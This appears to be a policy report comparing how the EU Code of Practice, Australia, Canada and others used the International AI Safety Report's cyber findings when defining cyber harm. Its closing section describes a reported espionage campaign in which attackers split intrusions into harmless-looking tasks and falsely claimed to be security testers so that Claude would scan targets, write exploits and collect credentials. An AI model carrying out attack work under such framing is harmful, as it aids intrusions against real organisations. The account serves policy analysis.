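The reference would have mattered more if it had stayed in the code. The drafters encouraged companies to use the same considerations to look for risks beyond the list, so a company unsure whether a new danger counted as systemic could have checked whether the Report covered it. The Report would also have reached the highest of the four levels, being named in the text of a European code.

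In the final chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, again write that they took "international approaches" into account when they chose the list of risks, but no longer give examples. The chapter does not name the Report.

The reference disappeared sometime between December 2024 and July 2025. The Commission published the third draft as four separate files on 11 March 2025, six weeks after the first full edition of the Report. The opening file, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), includes a promise to consider international approaches such as standards developed by AI safety institutes. The detailed measures for identifying risks are in the safety and security file, which would show whether the reference disappeared in March or later.

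In a note in the second draft, the AI Office points out that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every company, including those that do not sign the Code. It suggests that some of the considerations, and the list of risks itself, might belong in its own guidelines instead. The list stayed in the Code. The reference to the Interim Report may have moved to the guidelines for this reason, or the drafters may have cut it while shortening the text.

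The Interim Report's age could be another reason. The drafters wanted a "future-proof" Code that pointed companies to sources that are kept up to date, and the January 2025 edition replaced the Interim Report about six weeks after the second draft. But they could have avoided this by citing the series as a whole.

They had no general rule against naming outside research. Samwald and colleagues give a report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research organisation, as one example of guidance against which companies can compare their security measures. That report recommends specific protections, so a company can show how far it has followed them. The International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations for a company to follow, which probably puts it at a disadvantage in any code of practice, however good its science is.

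### How the definition of cyber offence grew

The definition changed a good deal between the first draft and the final chapter.

| Version | What counts as cyber offence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Risks related to "offensive cyber capabilities" | Finding or exploiting vulnerabilities |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Risks from offensive capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems | Automated discovery of vulnerabilities, writing programs to exploit them, scaling up attacks |
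| Final chapter, July 2025 | "Risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" | The same, plus operational use |

The final definition has a second sentence, under which the risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the damage attackers could do.

The drafters most likely adapted this sentence from their own earlier sentence about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rather than from the Report. The Report's January 2025 edition did find that AI was lowering the barrier to entry at individual steps of a cyberattack, but the drafters had already written almost the same words about weapons in December 2024, a month before that edition came out. The final chapter uses the same wording for both weapons and cyberattacks.

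The rest of the definition also has an earlier source. The first draft nearly copies the AI Act's recital, and "operational use", which the drafters added last, also appears there. The requirement that attacks be large-scale and sophisticated dates from December 2024. The whole definition can therefore be explained without the Report, although the drafters may still have found the January 2025 edition reassuring when they settled the final wording.

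The same caution applies to other terms that the Code and the Report share. Samwald and colleagues list the offence-defence balance among the factors that can make a model riskier, and it is also a central topic in the Report's cyber sections. But the term was already in the first draft of the Code and is common in security research.

### What the wording requires of companies

A company that signs the Code must assess cyber offence for every model the chapter covers, even if it thinks the danger is remote. The same requirement applies to three other risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

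The AI company first works out scenarios in which its model could contribute to an attack. For example, a gang might use the model to find a flaw in file-sharing software, then attack the freight company and thousands of others that run the same program. The AI company then gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

The company must then compare the result with risk tiers it has set. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Tiers are compulsory for cyber offence, though a company may use a different kind of criterion for some other risks. If the risk is unacceptable after allowing for a safety margin, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again.

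Unlike California's law, the Code sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of monetary damage that an attack must reach. The model also need not act alone, because a model that helps people hack can be "enabling" an attack. The gang's attack on a single freight company would probably still be too small to count, but a model that made such attacks easy for thousands of gangs might qualify.

The Code largely lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable, but the company has to justify its choice to the AI Office. It could use the Report in that justification. Samwald and colleagues suggest literature reviews, forecasts and interviews with experts as ways to gather evidence that does not depend on a particular model. The Report's cyber section would be an obvious source, though they do not require anyone to read it.

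Some of the rules on testing address problems that the Report describes. Companies have to get as much out of their models in tests as a real attacker could, so that the results do not understate the danger. The chapter also lists keeping test material out of the training data as one way to show that a test is sound. The January 2025 edition of the Report warned about both problems. But two months earlier, in the European Commission's first draft, the drafters had already told companies to minimise the risk of underestimating a model. These concerns are standard among people who test AI, so two groups of experts could easily have arrived at them separately.

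The Code also includes a precautionary principle, under which companies should take current trends into account when they identify risks, even if the data are too poor for a complete assessment. The European Commission's second draft traces this principle to the EU's founding treaties, so the drafters had a legal reason to act on incomplete evidence whatever the Report concluded. The Report describes a similar difficulty as the "evidence dilemma" but does not recommend how governments should resolve it.

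### Incidents and stolen models

The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting harm that has already happened. If a company learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days to tell the AI Office. The limit is two days if the model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Both limits also apply when the company has good reason to suspect a link.

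These breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. Unlike in California, stolen weights count even if nobody dies or is injured.

Companies must also protect their models against certain attackers, including outsiders who don't work for states. Samwald and colleagues describe these outsiders as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. These outsiders have substantial hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because attackers would gain little by stealing it.

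This description closely matches one of the attacker categories in RAND's study on model weights, which sorts attackers by their resources. The drafters evidently drew on that study for a concrete description of a hacking group. The Report surveys what AI can do for attackers in general, which is less useful for deciding how strong a company's defences should be.

### Routes that remain open

The Report could still come into use in the EU without any change to the Code. When companies look for risks beyond the compulsory four, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The chapter gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example of such an initiative. If the AI Office also endorsed the Report for this purpose, companies would have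 to consider its relevant findings and then use them when modelling the risk of cyberattacks.

The scientific panel can send the Commission a formal alert about a model, and the Commission can then decide that the model poses systemic risk even if its training fell below the computing threshold. An alert based on hacking ability would need evidence about that particular model. The Report could supply background, such as how far to trust capture-the-flag results, but it would rarely be recent or specific enough to justify an alert.

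### The United Kingdom

British officials have better access to the Report than officials of any other government, but access alone does not count as use on any of the four levels. A government can publish a scientific assessment for other countries and base its own laws on other material.

The dates of Britain's legislative plans suggest that the report could have had some influence on them. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the bills a government intends to introduce, the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. The Interim Report had been published two months earlier, and the first full edition followed six months after the speech. The government had not introduced a bill containing such requirements by November 2025, when it introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, announced in the same speech.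 These dates do not show whether a frontier AI bill followed in 2026.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers how operators of essential services, and some of their suppliers, protect their networks and report attacks. It builds on regulations from 2018 that define an incident by its effect on the security of a network or information system, whether or not the attacker used AI. That definition predates the Interim Report by six years, so the Report can confirm that such attacks are a growing problem but cannot be the source of the Bill's basic idea of harm.

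British ministers can also get evidence on AI and hacking directly from the National Cyber Security Centre, so a lack of British citations of the report would not show that officials had ignored the evidence.

The grades below cover only some EU texts. They exclude the Commission's guidelines, the papers of its Joint Research Centre and the work of the scientific panel. They also exclude UK sources, including debates in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, written answers, committee reports, research briefings and the papers on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Any of these could cite the report's findings on cyberattacks.

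| Document | Date | Use of the Report | Level of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, recital 110 | 2024 | Older than the first full edition | Not graded |
| Code of Practice, first draft | November 2024 | None | No citation found |
| Code of Practice, second draft, section on identifying risks | December 2024 | Interim Report named as one of four international documents | Cited only in general |
| Code of Practice, third draft | March 2025 | Safety and security file not covered | Not graded |
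| Code of Practice, final safety and security chapter | July 2025 | None | No citation found |

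## Use of the Report by governments in other countries

The Australian government has named the International AI Safety Report in at least two official policy documents, but not as evidence about cyberattacks. In Canada, Yoshua Bengio testified to a Senate committee five weeks after the February 2026 edition came out, but the committee's interim report does not mention that edition. Neither country had a law on frontier AI when these documents appeared, so neither had a legal definition of cyber harm that the Report could have shaped.

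Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, India, Japan, Kenya, New Zealand, Rwanda, Singapore and South Korea each nominate a member of the Expert Advisory Panel. A nomination does not commit a government to anything, so it does not show use of the Report in the way a citation does.

### Australia's choice of existing laws

In November 2024, an Australian Senate committee recommended a single law for the whole economy to regulate high-risk uses of AI. *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* (Dickinson, 2024) reported that the committee wanted the list of high-risk uses to include general-purpose models. This would have brought the models themselves under the law, although a model is not really a "use", since the same one can write a poem or malware. Drafters would then have had to decide which cyber dangers made a model high-risk.

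The Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025), released on 2 December 2025, keeps existing laws as the basis for dealing with AI and leaves each regulator to handle the harms in its own field. Most of these laws are technology-neutral, meaning the same rules apply whatever tool somebody uses.

For cyberattacks, the advantage of a technology-neutral law is that a court would not need to know whether a person or a chatbot wrote the program that broke into the freight company's server. Nor would it have to work out how much AI had added to the attack, which the Report found very hard to establish. The disadvantage is that such a law mainly applies to the gang, after the attack, and gives the AI developer no specific duty to find out beforehand whether its model is good at hacking.

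*Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of the Australian Government's plan, does not define cyber harm. The phrase "cyber threats" appears once, at the end of a list of emerging risks that also includes bias, privacy breaches and disinformation. Elsewhere in the chapter, the government writes more broadly that AI is likely to worsen existing national security risks and create "new and unknown threats".

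The Department of Home Affairs leads on those risks. Its work includes strengthening critical infrastructure and overseeing the security rules that government bodies follow when they authorise AI systems. Officials would manage a major AI incident under the government's general crisis framework. An AI company cannot tell from these arrangements whether a model that can find software flaws counts as a threat before anyone has used it in an attack.

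### The citation in the National AI Plan

The Australian government names the Report once in the safety chapter, in a section on international partnerships. It writes that Australia's involvement "lets us offer evidence and insights that inform global efforts" to prevent harm from AI. This sentence describes Australia supplying evidence to the Report and does not mention the government learning anything from it.

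The chapter's section on mitigating harms lists the government's work on AI security without citing the Report, though a finding about cyberattacks would obviously fit there. Strictly, the four levels of use apply to laws and the papers behind them, but the plan is the closest thing Australia had to a governing text on frontier AI. By the same standard, its use of the Report counts as "cited only in general".

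The citation is also slightly wrong. The government credits the Report to "UK Government 2025", but independent experts wrote it, and Britain only commissioned and published it. An Australian reader could easily mistake it for another government's policy paper. That defeats much of the purpose of citing it, because officials already have plenty of government papers but very few independent assessments with an international panel.

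The reference does not identify an edition either. By 2 December 2025, the January 2025 edition had been out for ten months, the First Key Update for seven weeks and the Second Key Update for one week. The sentence could refer to any of them, because it uses none of their contents.

### Australian summaries of the findings

Australia's industry department also publicises the Report's findings on a web page with a short summary of each full edition and each Key Update.

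The department's page for the January 2025 edition by Bengio and colleagues lists "hacking help" among the risks, between scams and unreliable answers. Its page for the 2026 edition, also by Bengio and colleagues, gives cyberattacks as its example of malicious use, which it presents as one of the harms AI is already causing. The change of emphasis is fair, because the evidence that attackers were using AI became much stronger between the two editions. The 2026 summary leaves out the finding that nobody knew whether AI had made attacks more common or more damaging.

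The Australian Government's *First key update* (2025), a page on the Report's first update, lists three findings: AI had improved at mathematics, coding and research, it was acting more autonomously, and some models might be able to recognise a test and mislead the people running it. The page understandably omits cyberattacks, since the update's own highlights did not mention them. But an official who read only this page would miss the update's judgement that the main near-term threat was people working with AI.

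The Australian government writes on its page about the Second Key Update that 12 companies published their own safety frameworks in 2025. The update states that over half of the frameworks, not all of them, were published that year. This small mistake is harmless here, but a similar one in a figure about hacking could do more damage, because busy officials may well read the summary and skip the Report.

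These pages do not support any law, so they are not assigned a level of use. They do show that Australians had several ways to learn about the findings. The department names Bronwyn Fox as the panel member for the January 2025 edition and Liming Zhu for the later publications. It also lists Australian contributors from civil society and industry, such as the Gradient Institute and Harmony Intelligence, and says the government's temporary AI expert group contributed to the first edition.

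### The reply to the Senate

The Australian government did not formally answer the Senate committee until 1 April 2026, eight weeks after the second full edition of the Report appeared. In its response, it again mentioned the Report only in connection with Australia's "contributions" to it (Australian Government, 2026).

The industry department prepared the response with 21 other agencies and departments, including the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for cybersecurity. Yet the response contains little about cyberattacks. Its examples of emerging risks include "nudify" apps, stalking tools, medical software and copyright. This is partly because many of the senators' recommendations concerned workers, artists, elections and automated decisions by government.

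The Australian government attributed to Home Affairs the judgement that AI is almost sure to enlarge and change the national security risks Australia already faces, and might also create new ones. It cited nothing else for this judgement, though the International AI Safety Report would have been a natural source. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues had found that AI mainly made existing kinds of cyberattack faster or larger, which supports the claim about existing risks in the case of cyberattacks.

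There may be good reasons for that. The judgement covers all of national security, and Home Affairs may have based it on intelligence that the Report's writers could not see. Still, senators had no published evidence for checking the judgement, and a reference to the Report would have supplied some.

### The institute that could use it

If the Report's cyber findings reach Australian regulators, they will most likely do so through the country's new AI Safety Institute. The government gave it A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The institute will test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators, but it will not be a regulator. Existing regulators are supposed to tell it about gaps in their laws.

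The government distinguishes between the upstream risks and downstream harms that the institute will study. Upstream risks are a model's capabilities and how developers build and train it. Downstream harms are what happens to people when somebody uses the system. For example, a model's ability to find the flaw in the freight company's server is an upstream risk, while the stolen customer records and the ransom demand are downstream harms.

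The Report would help the institute much more with upstream risks, where the Report's evidence is strongest, than with downstream harms in Australia. For those harms, the institute would need its own figures, and it plans to monitor how people in the country use AI and how it affects them.

Australia's AI Safety Institute says on its website that the Report and a network of government institutes that test AI are two international efforts that help keep the country "informed, credible and connected". This is closer to real use of the Report than the citation in the National AI Plan, because here Australia is receiving information as well as supplying it. But the institute does not refer to any specific finding, and it mentions cyber threats only when describing joint tests of AI agents that Australia took part in with other countries.

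The institute also works with the Australian Signals Directorate, leading AI companies and CSIRO, the science agency that employs Liming Zhu. Zhu could pass on the Report's findings in a meeting, and a search of official documents would not reveal it. The institute's other partners may give it newer evidence on hacking than an annual report can.

On the same web page, the institute wrongly says that "more than 30 countries" nominated the panel's members. The total exceeds 30 only if the EU, the OECD and the UN count as countries.

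### Bengio at the Canadian Senate

Canada has closer ties to the Report than almost any other country, since the chair and part of the secretariat are in Quebec. If personal connections were enough to get the Report into parliamentary documents, it would probably appear in Canada's.

The Senate of Canada authorized its social affairs committee to study AI in October 2025. The committee held six meetings between February and May 2026, heard from 29 witnesses and published an interim report in June. Bengio appeared on 12 March. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to the Report, and Deborah Raji, who contributed to its January 2025 edition, had appeared two weeks earlier.

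The senators quote all three and open their introduction with a remark by Bengio. But they do not name the International AI Safety Report in the text, the footnotes or the 45 endnotes, so the level of use is "no citation found".

One explanation is that the senators' endnotes consist mostly of quotations from witnesses and written submissions, so a document had little chance of appearing unless somebody brought it up. The senators did look further for their glossary, which draws on web pages by IBM and Google and on a British government discussion paper about frontier AI, so they were evidently willing to use a foreign government's publication on the same subject.

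The committee may also have found Bengio more useful than his report, and so had less reason to quote it. The committee's job was to make recommendations, which the Report is not allowed to do. Bengio, who chairs the Report, could give his own opinions when the senators questioned him as a witness. He called transparency "the number one necessary form of regulation" and argued for the precautionary principle, telling the senators that when there is doubt, "we need to be overprotective".

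But in the remarks from his testimony that the senators chose to print, he discusses scammers who imitate the voices of old people's children, and the American government's access to data held by American companies. He does not discuss AI that finds software flaws or breaks into networks.

### Cyberattacks in the senators' report

The senators mention cybersecurity only briefly. They include it in their own list of risks because much of Canada's data and digital infrastructure depends on foreign companies. They worry much more about who controls the systems than about what an attacker could do with AI.

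Three contributors came closer to the Report's subject. Alejandro Reyes of AI Safety Asia, a policy organisation, called AI a "crisis accelerator" and warned that incidents, including cyber incidents, might spread faster than governments could respond. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs AI Governance and Safety Canada, listed cyberattacks among the new problems AI had brought. The senators quoted him in an endnote to a paragraph about young people and chatbots.

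The third was Katrina Nicole Matheson, who made a written submission as an individual. She was concerned about people who use AI coding agents to build programs from instructions in ordinary language. Early research suggested that these programs were not secure enough and might contain serious vulnerabilities. The First Key Update had raised much the same problem eight months earlier, so the senators could have cited it to support her point.

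The interim report by the Canadian Senate's social affairs committee does not cite the International AI Safety Report. The committee left defence and national security to other committees, so the omission does not show that Canadian senators ignored cyberattacks.

### What Canada might borrow from abroad

The senators found that Canada had no comprehensive legal framework for AI in force. They want the government to create one urgently, with safety testing before companies release their systems and an independent regulator to enforce the rules. They also want it to follow the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay action when the harm could be serious or irreversible.

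The precautionary principle would make it easier to legislate on the Report's evidence. Drafters could act on good evidence about what models can do, provided they thought the possible harm was serious enough, instead of waiting, perhaps for years, for proof that AI had increased the number of cyberattacks. They would still have to decide which harm they meant, and the senators do not define it.

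They do suggest sources of ideas, including the EU's AI Act and code of practice, and California's SB 1047 and SB 53. The choice would matter a great deal for cyberattacks. Canadian drafters who copied SB 53's cyber provision would leave out models that only help people hack, while copying the EU's code would include such models if the attacks were large and sophisticated.

Canada could end up with a definition of cyber harm taken from California or the European Union. The Report would then have little influence on Canada's definition, even though its chair works in Montreal, because neither the Californian nor the European definition seems to have come from the Report.

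The first bill to follow the hearings was Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026. It would restrict social media for people under 16 and place duties on chatbot services, but the senators point out that it is not intended to regulate AI more generally. Their final report is due by the end of 2026. The priorities they list for the rest of the study include data sovereignty, jobs and the possible threat from superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities overall), but not cyberattacks.

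### The wording of AI for All

The Government of Canada published its main policy document, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (also called AI for All), on 4 June 2026. In it, the government promises to work with frontier AI companies and other countries to protect Canadians and critical systems from "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems".

This is more specific than the Australian wording, because it identifies both the source of the threat and some of the targets. But a threat "from" an advanced AI system could mean either an AI agent that breaks into a power company by itself or a gang that uses a chatbot to do so. The Report treats these as very different claims, with very different evidence for each. A strategy can leave the question open because it only commits the government to cooperate with companies, but a law that imposed duties on those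 companies would have to settle it.

The government also promises C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which will track new risks, carry out research and evaluate models. Separately, it plans to work with the police and intelligence agencies on Canadian technology for cyber defence and threat detection. Spending on cyber defence helps defenders without restricting anybody's research, so it avoids the dilemma that recurs in the Report's cyber sections.

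The strategy appeared four months after the second full edition of the Report, so its drafters had time to use the Report. They call Bengio one of the "godfathers of AI" in an account of Canada's scientific achievements. A reference to the Report would most naturally appear in the chapter on trusted partnerships and global alliances. The grades below do not cover that chapter, so the strategy has no grade for its use of the Report.

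The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *AI for All, Security for Whom?* criticises the strategy's treatment of allies. It says that eleven of Canada's twenty new economic and defence partnerships reportedly involve AI, but that the government describes them almost entirely in terms of markets, shared computing power and common standards, and gives no comparable attention to assessing threats together or sharing information about AI-enabled attacks.

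The Report could fill part of that gap, since it is a shared assessment and Canada already takes part in it. It can help allies agree on how serious the problem is. But it relies on published sources and a full edition comes out about once a year, so it can't warn an ally about an attack that is under way.

### Banks and a meeting in Ottawa

The most detailed Canadian list of AI cyber threats comes from the financial sector. In June 2025, the finance department, the financial regulator OSFI and the Global Risk Institute sponsored a workshop for 56 experts from banks, insurers, universities, technology companies and government. The Global Risk Institute's *FIFAI II* summarises the discussion and describes four kinds of threat:

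- tricking people and creating synthetic identities for fraud
- cyberattacks carried out with the help of AI
- weaknesses in AI products and services that banks obtain from other companies
- weaknesses in data that result from the use of AI

The list suits a regulator that supervises the potential victims. It includes both the dangers a bank takes on by using AI and attacks by criminals who use AI. The Report's 2026 edition makes a similar distinction by covering attacks on AI systems separately. The workshop summary has no level of use because it is neither a law nor a paper written to support one.

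Canadians have also discussed the Report outside official documents. Leaders of several AI policy organisations associated with government met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to talk about the February 2026 edition, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Some of them thought that "middle powers", perhaps led by Canada, should set rules for AI together. The Report gave them an occasion to meet, but it is hard to say how much its findings on cyberattacks had to do with that.

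Other Canadian legislators could still cite the Report. The House of Commons industry committee finished its hearings on AI on 16 June 2026 and planned to report in the autumn, according to Giuliani (2026). The ethics committee was also studying AI regulation. The House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) records a hearing with Tessari L'Allié on 26 January, eight days before the second edition came out. The grades below do not cover either committee's work.

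### India's endorsement

India hosted the February 2026 AI summit, and its government endorsed the Report more warmly than the Australian and Canadian governments did in their documents. Two days after the second full edition came out, the Report's office reissued its press release through PR Newswire, adding a statement by Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology.

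Vaishnaw said the Report was meant to help policymakers and others "shape national strategies". He singled out its material on testing models, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to take certain precautions if its model reaches a certain level of ability. He also said that risk management was still immature, with few quantitative benchmarks and large gaps in the evidence.

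The minister did not mention cyberattacks, but his last point applies to them. A company can promise to restrict a model once it becomes too good at hacking, but the promise means little unless someone can measure the model's hacking ability. The Report's account of misleading test scores is one of its most useful contributions to solving this problem. The minister's comment appeared in a press release, which is not a legal or preparatory document, so it counts as praise and is not assigned a level of use.

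The press release presents the cyber evidence more carefully than the edition's key findings do. It mentions that an AI agent ranked in the top 5% in a hacking contest but leaves out the 77% figure, which came from a different contest, so a minister who relied on the release would have avoided the worst of the confusion.

India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 and the declaration from the February 2026 summit are the documents that would show whether Indian officials used the findings. The guidelines came out about three months before the Report's second edition, so they could have cited only the earlier publications. The declaration came out after the second edition. This report does not grade either document.

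### Asia, Latin America and Africa

The timing of legislation also limits what a search could find in several other countries. Brazil's main AI bill, Bill 2338, dates from 2023, before the Interim Report existed. Its original text could not have cited the Report, but committee members could have cited it when they amended the bill. South Korea's legislature passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month before the first full edition was published. Officials wrote the implementing decree later, so the decree and its supporting papers are more likely to cite the Report.

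The January 2025 edition of the Report was already available when Japanese legislators passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025 and when the basic plan under the act was made.

China published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Its drafters could have used the January 2025 edition of the Report, and China had a nominee on the Report's panel. A reference to the Report is therefore possible but not necessarily likely, since Chinese officials also have their own experts and standards bodies.

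In Singapore, the kind of document that cites the Report matters more than the document's date. The Singapore Consensus sets priorities for AI safety research and creates no legal duties. A citation there would show that the Report had reached researchers and the officials who work with them. A citation in guidance from the country's Cyber Security Agency would be better evidence that the cyber findings had reached people who tell organisations how to protect themselves.

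The table does not include grades for the documents from these countries, or for any from New Zealand, Kenya or Rwanda, so it does not show whether their governments cited the Report or ignored it.

| Country | Document | Cyber wording | Use of the Report | Level of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | National AI Plan, safety chapter, December 2025 | "Cyber threats", without a definition | Named for Australia's involvement | Cited only in general |
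| Australia | Response to the Senate committee, April 2026 | National security risks, without a definition of cyber harm | Named for Australia's contributions | Cited only in general |
| Australia | Industry department's summaries of the Report | "Hacking help" and cyberattacks given as examples | Summarised for the public | Not graded |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute's web page | Cyber threats from AI agents, as a subject of joint tests | Named as a way to stay informed | Not graded |
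| Canada | Senate committee's interim report, June 2026 | Cybersecurity mentioned in passing | None | No citation found |
| Canada | AI for All strategy, June 2026 | "Cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems" | Chapter on alliances not covered | Not graded |
| India | Minister's statement, February 2026 | None | Praised for its material on managing risk | Not graded |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines and summit declaration | Not covered | Not covered | Not graded |
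| Brazil, China, Japan, Kenya, New Zealand, Rwanda, Singapore, South Korea | Laws, bills and guidelines | Not covered | Not covered | Not graded |

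## Whether legal definitions of cyber harm match the findings

The EU's definition of cyber harm fits the Report's findings fairly well. California's fits them badly on one point, because SB 53's cyber provision leaves out attacks that people direct with AI's help, which both the First Key Update and the 2026 edition treat as the main kind. The death and dollar figures in California's law also do not seem to come from the Report.

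A definition of cyber harm has five elements:

- who carries out the attack: AI alone, or people with AI's help
- which skills count
- the baseline for judging how much AI added
- how large the damage must be
- what is exempt as defensive work

If drafters leave one of these out, an AI company or a court has to settle it later.

### Who carries out the attack

The Report is more useful on this element than on any other. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call human-AI collaboration "the dominant paradigm for cyber operations in both research and practice". They leave lawmakers to decide whether an AI developer should share responsibility for an attack that a person directed.

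According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the provision applies only to attacks with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so meaningful human involvement of any one of these kinds excludes an attack. A gang could therefore leave nearly all the work to AI and still fall outside the provision by having one competent person approve each stage.

Two reasons could explain why SB 53 counts expert help with weapons but not with hacking. The first is that hardly anyone has a legitimate need for expert help with releasing a nerve agent, while security staff need expert help with hacking every day, and any good programming model provides some. The second is that a person who directs a hack is usually already committing a crime. However, the first reason is weakened by the damage threshold, which would exclude routine security work anyway because such work doesn't kill 50 people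 or destroy $1 billion of property.

A better defence of SB 53 is that it concerns foreseeable risks as well as past incidents. A developer has to consider what its model could do unsupervised, even if people have supervised every known attack. The provision was forward-looking in 2025, and the breach of Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 is much closer to what it describes than earlier attacks were.

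The EU's code of practice covers both supervised and unsupervised attacks, because "enabling" an attack is enough. The code lists the level of human oversight separately, among the factors that can contribute to a risk, so more autonomy can increase the risk a model poses but isn't required for the code to cover it.

### Which skills count

The strength of the evidence varies across the four skills that the EU's code gives as examples. The Report's evidence is strong for finding vulnerabilities and reasonably good for writing programs that exploit them. For "operational use", meaning AI that helps run a live attack, the 2026 edition relies heavily on one company's account of one campaign. For scaling up attacks, Bengio and colleagues found signs that AI was contributing but could not measure how much.

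SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it does not list any skills. The Report can help a developer choose tests of those capabilities and warn it about misleading scores, but it doesn't specify a score at which a model becomes too good at hacking.

The SB 53 provision on cyberattacks also covers conduct that would be theft if a human had done it, "including theft by false pretense". This wording fits the Report's evidence better than the word "cyberattack" does. Bengio and colleagues thought AI had contributed more clearly to phishing and deepfakes than to any other threat, and an AI system that ran scams by itself could meet the description of theft. However, the requirement that nobody supervise the model applies to scams too, so the provision excludes a fraudster who uses AI to write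 the messages.

### The baseline for judging what AI added

The 2026 edition describes experiments that measure how much a model helps people with biological weapons by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Its cyber section describes no such experiments, so lawmakers have to choose a baseline for cyberattacks themselves.

California's SB 53 and the EU's code use very different baselines. SB 53 excludes information that the public can already find in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its chatbot's advice by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. The exclusion also covers only information, not actions, so a developer can't rely on it if its model runs a freely available hacking tool against a freight company's server.

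The EU's code lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if the model scores no higher than a suitable older model on up-to-date tests and has no new features likely to increase the risk. Some duties then become lighter, such as giving outside evaluators access. The older model can be one that was on the market before the code came out, provided there are no reasonable grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable.

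California's baseline is what people could find without AI, so comparing a model with it comes close to measuring uplift as researchers define it. The EU compares a new model with the current situation to see whether it makes things worse. That is easier to test, but it reveals little about how much the older model was helping criminals.

### How large the damage must be

SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage have no evident source in the Report. The cyber section of the 2026 edition includes many percentages but no estimate of what a typical attack costs or how many people one might kill. The January 2025 edition uses Stuxnet and Heartbleed as examples but doesn't estimate what either cost.

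No scientific assessment could establish that $1 billion is the right threshold, because the choice depends on how much harm a society will accept before it places duties on companies. But the Report could have helped lawmakers understand the consequences of their choice by including a table of losses from past attacks, so they could see how many exceeded $1 billion and how many exceeded $100 million.

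SB 53 also requires the harm to come from a "single incident", which may matter as much as the dollar threshold. Suppose a gang used AI to attack 1,000 freight companies and each lost $2 million. The total would be $2 billion, but a court might treat the attacks as 1,000 separate incidents. The Report finds that AI mainly speeds up or enlarges existing kinds of attack, so it could plausibly do damage through many moderate attacks.

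Summaries of the law can obscure its threshold for harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists mass casualties or $1 billion in damage as one kind of catastrophic risk and an unsupervised cyberattack as another. Under the enacted text, the cyberattack must also cause harm on that scale, so an unsupervised attack that caused $10 million in damage and no mass casualties would not count.

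The EU's code avoids the problem by setting no figure. Samwald and colleagues give one example of how a company might present its estimates, a table of probabilities and damage with an entry for "X-Y EUR damage", leaving the company to fill in the numbers. A company may also use words such as "moderate" or "critical". This is consistent with the Report's lack of figures, but two companies could assess the same danger and disagree about whether it was acceptable.

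### What is exempt as defensive work

The Report describes the dual-use dilemma but leaves lawmakers to decide how to tell a defender from an attacker. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code has a general exemption for defensive work. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government, but this exclusion depends on who is acting, so it could cover an offensive operation by a federal agency. A court could still call a private security firm's authorised test a "cyberattack". Samwald and colleagues encourage safeguards that address specific risks while preserving beneficial abilities, but their example is biomedical research. They also suggest limiting some access to vetted users. Companies that sign the Code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules.

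### The intrusion that Anthropic reported

A real case shows how much these choices matter. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in mid-September, about two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of them.

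The attackers built software that divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Each job looked harmless by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defences.

A person then chose a target, and Claude mapped its systems and looked for weaknesses. When it found one, it wrote and tested a program to exploit it. A person reviewed the results and decided whether to break in. Inside the network, Claude collected passwords and tried them on other systems, though people had to authorise their use. It sorted the stolen data by how valuable it might be to a spy, and a person made the final decision about what to take.

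Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. If the shorter times in each example go together, and so do the longer ones, the operator accounted for about 3–5% of the total time. The percentage evidently depends on what is counted, and Anthropic doesn't explain exactly how it arrived at 80–90%.

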